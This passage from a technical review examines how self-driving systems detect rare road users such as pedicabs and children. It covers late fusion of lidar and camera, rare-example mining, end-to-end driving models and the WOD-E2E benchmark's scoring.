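A detector that learns from lidar and camera data together needs matching recordings from both sensors. If the researchers train a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, they can also train the camera detector on ordinary image collections, which are much larger and more varied. Drawing a rectangle on a photograph is also cheaper than fitting a 3D box to an object. nuScenes has 144,000 images with 3D labels for 23 classes, while COCO, a general image collection from 2014, has 330,000 images with rectangles for 80 classes.

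The table shows the gain from each step, with Co-DINO as the camera detector:

| Version | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint with shared final layers | 39.2 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| Hierarchy added | 40.4 | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 |
| Camera detections matched on the image | 48.1 | 78.8 | 52.9 | 16.9 |
| More training images | 52.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| Adjusted scores | 54.9 | 80.2 | 60.7 | 27.1 |
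| Combined scores | 57.0 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

Camera detections and extra images account for most of the improvement in rare classes. The final version scored 45.4 for strollers, 32.1 for children and 42.3 for personal mobility devices. CenterPoint had scored 0.1 for personal mobility devices, even with shared final layers. Of the 18 classes, this one is probably the closest to the unusual road users a robotaxi meets.

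Ma and colleagues think children are still difficult because a small child near the camera can look like a tall adult further away. Lidar measures the distance and could distinguish the two, but the system uses the camera's class whenever the detectors disagree.

#### Where late fusion still fails

Much of the remaining error comes from the camera detector. When the researchers replaced its results with perfectly labelled rectangles, the rare-class average rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The rest of the error comes largely from objects the lidar detector missed or placed badly.

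Late fusion can't recover an object that the lidar detector missed. In some of the paper's examples, the camera detector found cars that were mostly hidden, but the system discarded them because they had no lidar box. *CLOCs-R* (2026) describes the same limitation in CLOCs, an earlier late-fusion method.

Late fusion was also less accurate at longer distances, especially for rare classes. Within 30 metres, it scored 90.2 for adults, 37.0 for children and 48.9 for personal mobility devices. Beyond 30 metres, it scored 63.9 for adults, 1.5 for children and zero for personal mobility devices. The rare-class scores may be based on few examples. If they are accurate, the robotaxi in the earlier example, which could need 27 metres to stop from 12 metres per second, would have little room to spare after recognising a child. But it might well detect the child sooner, mistaking them for an adult,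 and could start slowing down then.

The method also depends on accurate calibration between the car's camera and lidar. Adding a rotation error of about one degree lowered the overall average from 57.0 to 54.3. Running both detectors at once took 360 milliseconds per frame on the researchers' hardware, during which a car moving at 12 metres per second would travel 4.3 metres. Ma and colleagues say that methods like theirs need further engineering before they can run in real time.

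### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scores above come from the revised version of Ma and colleagues' paper. The table compares them with earlier and competing results on the same 18 classes.

| Method | Sensors | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera filter, 2022 | Lidar and camera | 43.6 | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 |
| Late fusion, earlier version | Lidar and camera | 51.4 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
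| FOMO-3D, 2025 | Lidar and camera | 54.6 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| CCF, 2026 | Lidar and camera | 47.1 | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| SemLT3D, large image network, 2026 | Camera | 41.1 | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |
| Late fusion, revised version | Lidar and camera | 57.0 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

The revised late-fusion method has the best results in the table. Replacing its lidar detector, CenterPoint, with CMT-L raised the overall average slightly, to 57.1. CMT-L alone scored only 1.1 for rare classes, but combined with the camera detector it scored 29.2, the same as CenterPoint in that combination.

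Ma and colleagues retrained CCF, a new general-purpose detector, on all 18 classes. It nearly matches late fusion on common classes but scores 20 points lower on rare ones. Better detection of cars and adults apparently doesn't by itself improve detection of rare classes such as strollers.

Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe FOMO-3D, a detector from the self-driving company Waabi that uses models trained on vast numbers of internet images. One of these, OWLv2, was trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs and can search an image for anything a user describes in words. Another uses the image to estimate how far away things are. FOMO-3D combines their results with lidar data to locate the objects in 3D, so it can add objects that its lidar detector missed.

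To test how much OWLv2 mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a camera detector trained on driving images. The rare-class average fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while scores for the common classes hardly changed. This is good evidence that a detector can use other kinds of images to learn about objects that are rare in driving data.

FOMO-3D also did better than late fusion in tests on Waabi's own highway recordings, which reach 230 metres ahead. It scored 68.7 for people, compared with 58.4 for the lidar detector alone and 58.3 for the researchers' own version of late fusion. The researchers explain that vehicles on a busy highway often hide one another, which makes matching on the image unreliable. Late fusion's lead on city streets may therefore not extend to highways.

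However, FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving vehicle. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings automatically, or training a smaller, faster model on its results.

Detecting rare classes is harder without lidar. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) trains a camera-only detector to use what another model has learned about how images relate to words. With a smaller image network, this raised the rare-class average from 3.2 to 6.0 but lowered the common-class average from 53.3 to 50.9. With a larger network, the rare-class average reached 20.8, but the paper gives no result for that network without the new method, so it's unclear how much the method contributed.

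More examples also help. Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, has 26 classes and an even greater imbalance, 2,500 to one, but more examples of each rare class. CenterPoint scored 30.2 on its rare classes, compared with 3.5 on nuScenes, and late fusion raised the Argoverse 2 score to 45.3. Ma and colleagues think the extra examples explain CenterPoint's higher score, though the two datasets also have different classes and sensors.

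### Forecasts, driving and classes without labels

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that detection scores don't measure how well a vehicle drives. None of these experiments passed the new classes to a forecaster or planner. A detector might learn to recognise strollers from 300 annotations, but if those annotations came from eight encounters, a forecaster would have only eight examples of how strollers move.

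It's also unclear which improvements in AP would make a vehicle safer. Labeling a police officer as an officer rather than an ordinary adult could matter a great deal if the officer is directing traffic, but hardly at all if the officer is walking along the sidewalk. To find out, researchers would have to run the same planner with the old and new detectors and compare what the vehicle does.

Every class in these tests had labelled training examples, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would detect a pedicab with no class of its own. The methods that help detect strollers could make such a pedicab harder to detect. If the camera detector doesn't assign the pedicab to any class, the 2022 filter removes the lidar detection unless another camera detection is nearby. Late fusion keeps the lidar detection but cuts its score by 60%, which could push it below the threshold for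 reporting an object. A vehicle that uses either method still needs a separate class-agnostic detector whose detections can't be removed for lack of a camera match.

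## Finding rare examples and releasing the updated system

Detectors recognise rare classes much better when they are trained on more labelled examples. A robotaxi company has far more recordings than any public dataset, but most of them show ordinary traffic, and labelling everything would cost too much. The company therefore has to find the few seconds that are worth labelling by hand.

### Measuring how common an object is

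*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo researchers searched for rare objects without specifying in advance which kinds to look for. They first trained a detector on a small set of labelled recordings and ran it on the unlabelled ones. For each object it detects, the detector calculates a long list of numbers describing that part of the scene. The researchers condensed this list to ten numbers, called the object's features. Objects that are similar in the detector's calculations have similar features.

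A second network, called a flow model, then estimates how densely other objects crowd around those features. Sedans form a dense cluster, while a flatbed trailer has few neighbours. The flow model learns a reversible function that turns the features, x, into ten other numbers, z, which follow a standard bell curve. The density of a bell curve is easy to calculate, and the model converts it back into the density of the original features:

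log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the features near x. With a single feature, if the function squeezes a range of values to a tenth of its width, the density of the original values is a tenth of the density of the squeezed values. The rareness score is −log p(x), so the objects with the lowest density get the highest scores.

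This score doesn't depend on class names, so it also finds odd members of common classes. In the Weights & Biases podcast interview *Drago Anguelov — Robustness, Safety, and Scalability at Waymo*, Waymo's head of research says the vehicle class is mostly ordinary sedans but also includes things like a cement mixer with a trailer. He doesn't want to name every such combination. In the Waymo dataset, the "vehicles" that the flow model rated rarest included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp, a motorcycle underneath a trailer and some boxes that annotators had labelled wrongly.

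The flow model rated pedestrian features from the vehicle detector as much less probable than vehicle features. A pedicab labelled as a cyclist or a vehicle could stand out in the same way. But the method scores only detected objects, so it would never select a pedicab that the detector missed completely.

### Why rare is different from hard to see

A common way to choose examples is to train several detectors and label the objects they disagree on. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance of five detectors' scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.13, while five scores near 0.9 have a variance near zero.

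Disagreement between detectors often picks out objects that are merely hard to see. Anguelov's example is a car at the far end of a parking lot that returns only five lidar points. The detectors disagree about its bounding box because five points are too few to determine one, and labelling a thousand more such cars wouldn't change that. By contrast, the sensors measure a pedicab ten metres away in daylight well, and the detectors disagree about it only because they have been trained on so few examples.

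The researchers tested this distinction by discarding every object that had 200 lidar points or fewer, or was at least 50 metres away. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones, since only about 4% of vehicles are that long. Among the objects on which the detectors disagreed most, the filter raised the share of these large vehicles from 13.7% to 24.6%. Large vehicles made up 30.6% of the flow model's selections without the filter and 31.9% with it, compared with 2.6% of a random selection.

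A threshold of 200 points would exclude many smaller road users. The researchers lowered it to ten for a separate test on pedestrians. A company looking for pedicabs would probably need a threshold between the two.

### What 1,268 labelled tracks achieved

Jiang and colleagues kept the labels on 10% of the Waymo dataset's training recordings and hid them on the other 90%. Each method could then choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those in the unlabelled recordings, for people to label.

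They set the budget in tracks because labelling tools let a person annotate an object through a whole recording at once, which costs less than labelling each moment separately. The software takes the object with the highest rareness score, and a person checks that it exists and labels its entire track. The software then removes every other detection that overlaps this track, so that one unusual truck doesn't use up the budget, and moves on to the next object.

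This leaves most objects in each recording without human labels, and the detector would learn to treat them as background. The researchers filled the gaps with automatic labels, which came from the detector itself in some tests and from an auto-labeller in others. The auto-labeller is a stronger system that runs after the drive and can use measurements from before and after each moment.

| Extra tracks that people labelled | Source of the other labels | All vehicles (AP) | Large vehicles (AP) |
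|---|---|---|---|
| None | Detector | 85.4 | 35.0 |
| Random | Detector | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Detectors disagree | Detector | 86.9 | 35.3 |
| Detectors disagree, hard objects removed | Detector | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Largest predicted boxes | Detector | 86.5 | 49.8 |
| Rarest according to the flow model | Detector | 88.2 | 48.3 |
| None | Auto-labeller | 90.2 | 41.9 |
| Rarest according to the flow model, hard objects removed | Auto-labeller | 90.4 | 57.1 |
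| All | None needed | 89.5 | 60.2 |

The two disagreement rows are the best evidence that rare objects differ from hard ones. Both use scores from the same five detectors, but filtering out the hard objects raised the large-vehicle score by 12.5 points. Without that filter, 1,268 human labels barely improved the large-vehicle score.

The paper's main result is a 30.97% relative improvement on rare objects. This appears to compare a score of 57.1 with 43.6, the score given in the paper's introduction for automatic labels alone, a gain of 13.5 points. The results table lists 41.9 for the same kind of baseline, which would make the improvement 36%.

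Using size as a stand-in for rareness makes the test less informative. Labelling the largest predicted boxes worked slightly better on large vehicles than the flow model under the same conditions, though it did worse on vehicles overall. The flow model might find a pedicab, which a size-based rule never would, but the main results can't show how much better it would be at that.

With twice the budget, the method scored 61.2 on large vehicles, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that using 16% of the human labels can match using all of them. This holds only if the boxes don't have to be very accurate. For these scores, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total space the two boxes cover. When the researchers required 70%, full labelling scored 45.8 on large vehicles, and the versions using the flow model scored between 41.5 and 44.3. On the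 5% of vehicles that the flow model rated rarest, full labelling scored only 17.8.

The pedestrian test had a similar outcome with a larger budget of 10% of the remaining tracks. On the rarest 5% of pedestrians, the method scored 6.0, compared with 3.8 for random labelling and 11.1 for full labelling. It found more useful examples than random selection did, but the detector still missed or misplaced most unusual pedestrians.

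### Finding rare objects from descriptions

Camera images can help find objects that a lidar detector misses. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from Cruise that uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The model describes what is unusual in each image, and a language model reduces the description to keywords. The software then ranks each moment by its least common keyword, rarest first. If "rickshaw" appeared in only three descriptions out of a million, those three moments would rank near the top, even if the lidar detector had missed the pedicab.

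The model makes mistakes, such as describing a yellow wall as a yellow truck. These mistakes do less harm than wrong labels would, because the keywords only determine what a person looks at next. Wrong descriptions of strange objects also tend to be unusual, so the software still selects the images.

In a test with the same 10% and 3% split of the Waymo dataset, VLMine scored 38.0 on vehicles at least 8 metres long, compared with 27.1 for what Ye and colleagues label as Waymo's flow-model method. But they describe that method as an ensemble of five detectors, which is a different technique in the original paper, so the comparison is weak evidence that descriptions work better than a flow model. Combining the two rankings worked best for pedestrians no taller than 1.4 metres, scoring 21.6 compared with 18.7 for VLMine alone.

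Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, used descriptions to search nuScenes for particular classes. One detector trained on a random 20% of the data, and another on a random 10% plus a further 10% chosen for bicycles and motorcycles. The second detector scored higher on both bicycles (11.2 versus 7.5) and motorcycles (34.6 versus 31.1). Training on all the data gave 37.4 for bicycles, a much larger gain than choosing the examples produced.

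### Collecting and labelling pedicabs

These methods help a company discover which classes its system lacks. Once engineers know that pedicabs are missing, they can search for them directly, but they first need to define what counts as a pedicab. No company appears to have published its definition of a new class or its reasons for choosing that definition.

The definition of a pedicab would have to specify whether one box covers the driver, the bench and the passengers, and whether an unattended pedicab belongs to the same class. Annotators would also need to know when to label a passenger stepping off as a pedestrian. Any pedicabs already labelled as cyclists or vehicles would need new labels, or the detector would be trained on contradictory examples.

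Several companies have described tools for searching old recordings. Waymo's *Seeing is Knowing* (2020) explains that the company's engineers used to look for scooter riders by searching for objects of a certain height travelling at up to 20 mph, but this returned too many other objects. Waymo's newer tool gives every recorded object an embedding and finds those closest to a query image, which can be a photograph from the internet or a drawing. Engineers could therefore search for pedicabs using a single picture of one. *Searchable Ground Truth* (Ashmawy, Chao and Yi, 2019) describes a search engine for rare scenes at Uber, and Intel says that Mobileye can search 200 petabytes of driving data using queries in ordinary language.

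Waymo had 20 million miles of recordings when it described its tool. If its cars had met a pedicab once every 100,000 miles, a perfect search would have found 200 encounters. At 40 annotations per encounter, that would make 8,000 annotations, enough to move pedicabs from the "rare" group in the nuScenes experiments to the middle one. Many of those encounters might involve the same few pedicabs on the same streets, which would limit the variety of the examples.

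Labelling can be partly automatic. Motional, another robotaxi company, sends scenes with detection errors to human annotators. For wrong forecasts, it can create training data automatically with an offline perception system, which Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) describes. But an auto-labeller trained on the old classes lacks a pedicab class, just as the car's own detector does, so people would have to label the first pedicabs. In the Waymo study, automatic labels alone raised the overall score to that of full human labelling, but the score for large vehicles was still 18 points behind.

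Newer tools may reduce that manual work. Motional uses Omnitag to search data from several kinds of sensor with machine learning instead of hand-written rules (Ho, 2025, *Technical Speaking*). A detector like FOMO-3D, which Yang and colleagues built around models trained on internet images, might propose boxes for pedicabs before anyone has labelled one. People still check the results. For the nuReasoning dataset, Motional used both people and models to verify 20,000 unusual clips, totalling 105 hours, from 10,000 hours of human driving.

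### Generating pedicabs that no car has recorded

A company that can't find enough examples can create them. Oxa, a self-driving software company, uses NVIDIA's Cosmos models to generate scenes from text and images, including scenes with poor lighting or partly hidden hazards. An engineer could ask for a pedicab in the rain at night and get hundreds of versions.

Training on realistic generated scenes may not improve a detector. A company could test this by training one detector on real recordings and another on the same recordings plus generated pedicabs, then testing both on real pedicabs that were not in the training data. No company appears to have published such a test for pedicabs.

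The closest measured result comes from the nuScenes experiments, in which pasting copies of real rare objects into other scenes improved detection of rare classes but worsened detection of common ones. Those copies had real shapes and lidar points, which a generated pedicab might lack. A detector trained on generated pedicabs could therefore learn to recognise flaws that no real pedicab has.

Generated motion is harder to trust than generated appearance. If an engineer decides that simulated pedicabs stop at the kerb once every 200 metres, the forecaster will learn to expect that, whether or not pedicabs in Austin stop that often.

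### A new class or a second classifier

The company can add "pedicab" to the detector's list of classes, or keep detecting pedicabs as cyclists and add a second classifier that distinguishes them from other cyclists. Buehler (2023), in *Technically Speaking*, describes Motional's Second-Stage Vision Network, which takes the second approach.

Motional's main detectors find objects and assign broad classes such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a tracker links the detections over time. The software then crops the object from the last several camera images and passes the crops to a second network. One shared part of that network encodes the images, and separate final layers determine specific attributes, such as whether a vehicle has flashing lights or whether a pedestrian is directing traffic. The results go to the forecaster and the planner.

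The second network could also check whether each detected cyclist is a pedicab. The main detector wouldn't change, so its scores for cars and pedestrians couldn't get worse. If the second network failed to recognise a pedicab, the vehicle would still treat it as a cyclist, which is probably the best of the usual classes. The pedicab's broad class would also stay the same, so a tracker that links only matching classes wouldn't lose it when the second network's answer changed.

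The second network can't correct every error from the first stage. It never receives a pedicab that the detectors miss, and if they label the pedicab a vehicle, a check limited to cyclists won't catch the error. If the box covers the driver but not the bench, the crop may leave out the bench too, and the planner still has the wrong width. Cameras also work less well in the dark, when many pedicabs are busy.

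Motional shows the network rare classes more often during training and asks people to label the crops the network is least certain about. The Waymo results suggest filtering out small or blurred crops first, since selecting by uncertainty alone tends to pick images that are hard to classify. Buehler gives no accuracy figures, so the argument for this design is based on how it works. It seems the safer way to start for pedicabs. A separate top-level class would be better if the main detector often missed pedicabs or drew inaccurate boxes around them, because the detector would need to learn their shape.

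### Teaching the forecaster and the planner

A forecaster that has never received the class "pedicab" has not learned how to use it. Anguelov told Weights & Biases that when a research model produces new signals, the models that depend on it can break and need fixing too. Developers therefore have to train the forecaster on the new class before the detector starts reporting it on the road.

The recordings show what rare road users did next, so they provide the correct forecasts for training, as they do for other road users. For rare manoeuvres, Cruise's software compared each forecast with what the road user did in the recording, and the mismatches became training examples (VentureBeat, 2020). Cruise said this had made its forecasts highly accurate for U-turns, which its cars encountered fewer than 100 times a day, and for three-point turns, which were about half as common.

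Forecasting needs more recordings than detection because a 20-second recording may contain thousands of views of cars and people but only one interesting interaction, or none. For Waymo's public datasets, Anguelov's team decided that they needed about 100,000 recordings for behaviour, compared with 2,000 for perception. The 200 pedicab encounters in the earlier calculation might be enough for a detector to learn a pedicab's shape, but perhaps only 30 of them would show the pedicab stopping to let passengers off.

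The planner also needs new settings, such as how long to wait behind a stopped pedicab and how much room to leave for passengers getting off. No company appears to have published how it adjusts a planner for a new class of road user. Waymo reports that its cars give cyclists extra room where they can, but does not explain how its engineers chose the distance or tested alternatives.

### Testing and release

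Before using the new software on public roads, the company can test it on a closed course and in simulation. Waymo stages situations with real cyclists at its test sites and repeats them with small changes. Ideas for these situations come from crash databases, Waymo's own drives and employees who cycle. In simulation, its engineers add another cyclist to a recorded scene or change the riders' speed. They have also tried a bicycle that covers 100 metres in two seconds.

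Waymo can also replay real events. In Phoenix, a cyclist riding on the sidewalk fell into the road in front of one of its cars, and the person behind the wheel took over. The company says a simulation showed that the car would have responded safely on its own, and that the car had already moved over to give the cyclist more room. Replay works well when the other road user would have done the same thing whatever the car did. But a pedicab driver may respond to the car by speeding up or waving it past, so a simulated pedicab driver has to react realistically. If engineers build that simulated driver from the same few recordings used to train the forecaster, the test may repeat the forecaster's mistakes instead of exposing them.

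The company then has to check that nothing else has got worse, which is called regression testing. Porsche's *The Big Loop* describes this process for adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance feature. Engineers run the new model on an existing set of test recordings and test it in a car only if it performs better than the previous one. Cruise applied a similar rule to its forecasting models, according to VentureBeat.

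A company that checks only the average score can miss a decline in one class. In Tsujimoto's experiment, choosing more examples of bicycles and motorcycles raised the average over ten classes by 1.4 points, but the score for buses fell from 59.7 to 58.1, though that drop could be due to chance.

Adding a pedicab class is most likely to cause problems for ordinary cyclists, whom the software may mistake for pedicabs. As a hypothetical example, suppose the fleet passes 10,000 cyclists for every pedicab, and the new software mistakes one cyclist in 1,000 for a pedicab. It would then detect ten false pedicabs for each real one, and the car might hang back behind cyclists who had no intention of stopping. The test set therefore needs many cyclists as well as the new pedicabs.

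Porsche also describes shadow mode, in which the new software runs in the car on the same sensor data while the old software keeps control. This could provide more pedicab encounters for the final check, but slowly. To be 95% confident that the new version misses fewer than 1% of pedicabs, a company would need about 300 independent encounters without a miss. If Waymo's cars met one pedicab every 100,000 miles, that would take nearly eight weeks at the company's current mileage. Sending cars to downtown Austin on festival weekends would be quicker, though repeated encounters with the same pedicabs would provide less evidence.

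Once the software passes, releasing it is comparatively simple. Waymo says it updates its whole fleet when it improves how its cars behave around cyclists. Its fix for towed vehicles took about three weeks to reach every car. Motional can run the same search on new recordings whenever its cars are collecting data, so the search for pedicabs can continue after the release and supply examples for the next version.

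## Driving models that do not depend on a list of classes

Adding a pedicab class means labelling recordings and then retraining the detector, the forecaster and the planner. An end-to-end driving model, which goes straight from camera images to a path for the vehicle, could avoid much of this work because it doesn't need to assign the pedicab to a class.

An end-to-end model learns mostly by imitation. Its training data pairs what the cameras recorded at each moment with the path the vehicle then took. If the drivers in those recordings slowed down behind tractors, street sweepers and loaded bicycles, the model can learn to do the same without anyone labelling those vehicles. It still needs recorded examples, though, and the recordings may not include any pedicabs.

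Many recent driving models start from a vision-language model. Supporters expect its general knowledge to cover objects that aren't in any driving dataset's list of classes. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a research competition, cites the "world knowledge" of large language models as a reason to explore this approach.

### How a caption could affect braking

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind from the chip company NVIDIA. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, then writes a short explanation of what the vehicle should do and why. A second network uses the images, motion and explanation to generate a path. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in five steps into a sequence of accelerations and curves for about the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the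 explanation.

Suppose such a model has never driven near a pedicab, but its earlier training included pictures of pedicabs with captions about tourists and fares. When a pedicab slows ahead, the model might write, to use an invented example, "slow down for the pedicab dropping off passengers". The path network was trained on no examples of pedicabs, but it has probably learned what drivers do when a taxi or bus drops off passengers, so it could brake in a similar way. A conventional system that labels the pedicab a cyclist has less basis for predicting the stop.

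However, captions rarely include measurements, so the model won't learn from them how wide the bench is or how slowly a loaded pedicab pulls away. If the path network relies on what it learned from taxis, it may predict that the pedicab will accelerate like a car, the same error a wrong class can cause.

### How Waymo found its rare scenes

WOD-E2E is a Waymo dataset for testing end-to-end models on rare scenes. Waymo (2025) introduced it with a competition that March. It contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, made with eight cameras and no lidar. The examples on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a fallen scooter.

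Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, explain how they chose the scenes. Waymo's software had already detected and tracked the road users in the company's recordings, so the researchers could write rules to find events such as a cyclist losing control. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People reviewed the results and kept about 30% of them, which left roughly 0.03% of the original miles. (Waymo's competition page gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

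Xu and colleagues don't report how many scenes involve unusual road users. They sort the scenes into 11 categories, none of them for rare vehicles such as pedicabs. "Special Vehicles" covers emergency vehicles, "Cyclists" covers groups of riders and riders who lose control, and "Foreign Object Debris" includes animals and furniture. The closest is "Spotlight", for which the researchers used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to search for particular rare objects. The overall score averages the 11 categories, so Spotlight counts for one-eleventh of it.

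The search rules also depend on the kind of labels that end-to-end models are meant to avoid. If Waymo's software had labelled a pedicab as an ordinary cyclist, a rule for finding cyclists in trouble would have missed it. The Gemini search could still have found it, but only if someone had thought to search for pedicabs.

### What the raters judged

For each scene, human raters picked the moment when the vehicle had to make a decision. A separate model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software and raters narrowed these down to three. Each path started with 10 points. The raters deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when a path had several faults. The best path in each scene scored at least 6.

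A model taking the test receives the camera images, the vehicle's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It predicts a path, which the rater feedback score compares with each of the three rated paths after three seconds and after five:

score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for that path, and r is the model's error divided by the allowed error. The forward and sideways errors have separate limits, and r is the larger of the two ratios. At 11 metres per second or faster, the model may be off by 4 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre sideways after three seconds. After five seconds, it may be off by 7.2 metres forwards or backwards and 1.8 metres sideways. The limits are tighter at lower speeds.

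A path within the limits gets the raters' full score, and one at twice the limits gets a tenth of it. The calculation uses the rated path that gives the highest result, averages the results for the two times, and sets a minimum of 4 for the average.

These limits are too loose to judge how safely a vehicle follows a pedicab. In the earlier example, a robotaxi travelling at 12 metres per second is 30 metres behind a pedicab travelling at 4. Suppose the raters gave 10 points to a path that brakes immediately at about 1.3 m/s². If a model brakes equally hard but starts a second later, the robotaxi is 3.2 metres too far forward after three seconds and 5.8 metres after five. Both errors are within the limits, so the model also scores 10. But after five seconds, the robotaxi is about 25 centimetres behind the pedicab and still closing at nearly 3 metres per second.

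A path that never brakes would hit the pedicab and still score 4, assuming no rated path was closer to it. Under the sideways limit, a path could also pass the pedicab 90 centimetres closer than the rated one, using up nearly all of a three-foot gap, and lose no points.

Waymo says it made the forward limit four times as large as in an earlier competition because cameras measure distance imprecisely. A real vehicle would also replan during those five seconds and might correct the mistake.

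The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), compares the rater feedback score with simulations in which a vehicle followed the rated paths while other traffic reacted to it. The score picked the same best path as the simulation's safety and progress measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance error, a more common measure. This is good evidence for the raters' judgement but weak evidence that the limits around the rated paths are right, because the vehicle followed the paths themselves.

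### Scores with and without a language model

Waymo's baseline is a simplified driving model built on Gemini. On an internal set of rare scenes, Xu and colleagues raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 by training it on WOD-E2E, to 7.30 by adding more cameras, and to 7.39 by having it generate several paths for each scene.

Poutine, which writes out its reasoning before choosing a path, scored 7.986 on the public test, the best result among the 2025 models that Xu and colleagues discuss. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported the highest published score, 8.135, using Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version of NVIDIA's model.

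Models that don't start from a language model have done almost as well. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) points out that RAP, one of the highest scorers, is such a model. *DriveMA* (2026) gives separate results for Spotlight, the category closest to unusual objects:

| Model | Starts from a language model | Overall score | Spotlight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 | 6.670 |
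| UniPlan | No | 7.780 | 6.654 |
| RAP | No | 8.043 | 7.204 |
| DriveMA-2B | Yes | 8.060 | 7.251 |

All four models did worse on Spotlight than overall. DriveMA-2B beat RAP there by only 0.047 points, though it should have had a clear lead if general knowledge made a large difference with rare objects. The models differ in other ways too, so the small gap doesn't rule out a benefit, but it does show that a driving model can get close to the best scores without a language model.

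Xu and colleagues found some evidence in favor of using language. Adding driving data from other sources clearly helped the models that use language but barely helped those that don't. They suggest that written reasoning lets a model apply general knowledge across datasets that look different. However, AutoVLA, which also reasons in words and uses the same family of language model as Poutine, scored only 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two models to Poutine's final training stage, which rewarded it directly for a high rater feedback score.

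General knowledge may also be too vague for steering. *Vision and Language* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on Waymo's end-to-end data, a planner's paths didn't improve when it was given a vision-language model's summary of the whole image. The paper suggests that a planner needs the locations of objects, which a summary of the whole scene may not preserve.

### What written reasoning added to Alpamayo-R1

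To test more directly whether reasoning helps, NVIDIA's researchers trained three versions of the same model on the same recordings. The first learned only to predict a path, the second to name the manoeuvre before predicting, and the third to write a full explanation before predicting. Each version proposed six paths, and the researchers measured the average error of the closest one over about six seconds.

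| What the model writes first | Error in ordinary scenes | Error in hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| The manoeuvre | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| A full explanation | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Having the model write explanations reduced its error in hard scenes by about 12%, and having it name only the manoeuvre gave half of that improvement. The hard scenes weren't specifically ones with unfamiliar road users. NVIDIA's full dataset also covers 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, so it may well include pedicabs.

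The researchers then tested the path-only and full-explanation versions in 75 difficult simulated scenes. With explanations, the vehicle left the road in 11% of scenes instead of 17%. It came too close to another road user in 3% instead of 4%, a difference of less than one scene and well within the margin of error. The test has the usual weakness of replayed drives, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the vehicle did.

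This approach also needs its own kind of labelling. NVIDIA prepared explanations for 700,000 clips, using software and human reviewers.

### When the explanation is right and the path is wrong

A model can describe a scene correctly and still drive badly. In another experiment, NVIDIA's researchers rewarded their model for explanations that a larger reasoning model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the planned manoeuvre fell from 62% to 53%, and the path error rose slightly. When the researchers also rewarded agreement between explanation and manoeuvre, the matching share rose to 85% and the path error fell below its original level.

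Seo and Joa studied how much influence the explanation should have on the path. Alpamayo 1.5 also builds its path in small steps. At each step, the researchers calculated the adjustment the model would make with the explanation and without it, then combined the two:

adjustment = without + w × (with − without)

The explanation has no effect when the weight w is 0, and the model works as NVIDIA designed it when w is 1. For example, if the adjustment would be 2 with the explanation and 1 without it, a weight of 0.5 gives 1.5. Seo and Joa also trained a small controller to choose the weight at every step.

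They measured how far the model's plans departed from recorded drives, and then let it drive in 300 simulated scenes:

| Weight on the explanation | Departure from recorded drives (lower is better) | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.98 | 262 | 7 |

Removing the explanation brought the plans slightly closer to the recorded drives but led to more collisions when the model was driving. The explanations therefore seem to help, although the comparison with recorded drives alone would suggest the opposite. But NVIDIA trained this model to use explanations, so it may do worse without them than a model trained without them would. Each version drove each scene only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

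In one of Seo and Joa's examples, the explanation calls for a lane change when there is no lane to move into, and the original model tries to follow it. In another, the explanation reads correctly, but the planned path goes much too far forward. A model could similarly write, correctly, that a pedicab is stopping and then brake too late.

### Rare situations in driving data

General knowledge of objects doesn't give a model practice in driving around them. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a language-based driving model that often recovers poorly after a mistake, such as changing lanes too early. The paper attributes this to training data that consists mostly of expert driving and rarely shows a vehicle recovering from a mistake. A model that has followed a pedicab too closely could have the same difficulty, even if it recognises the pedicab correctly.

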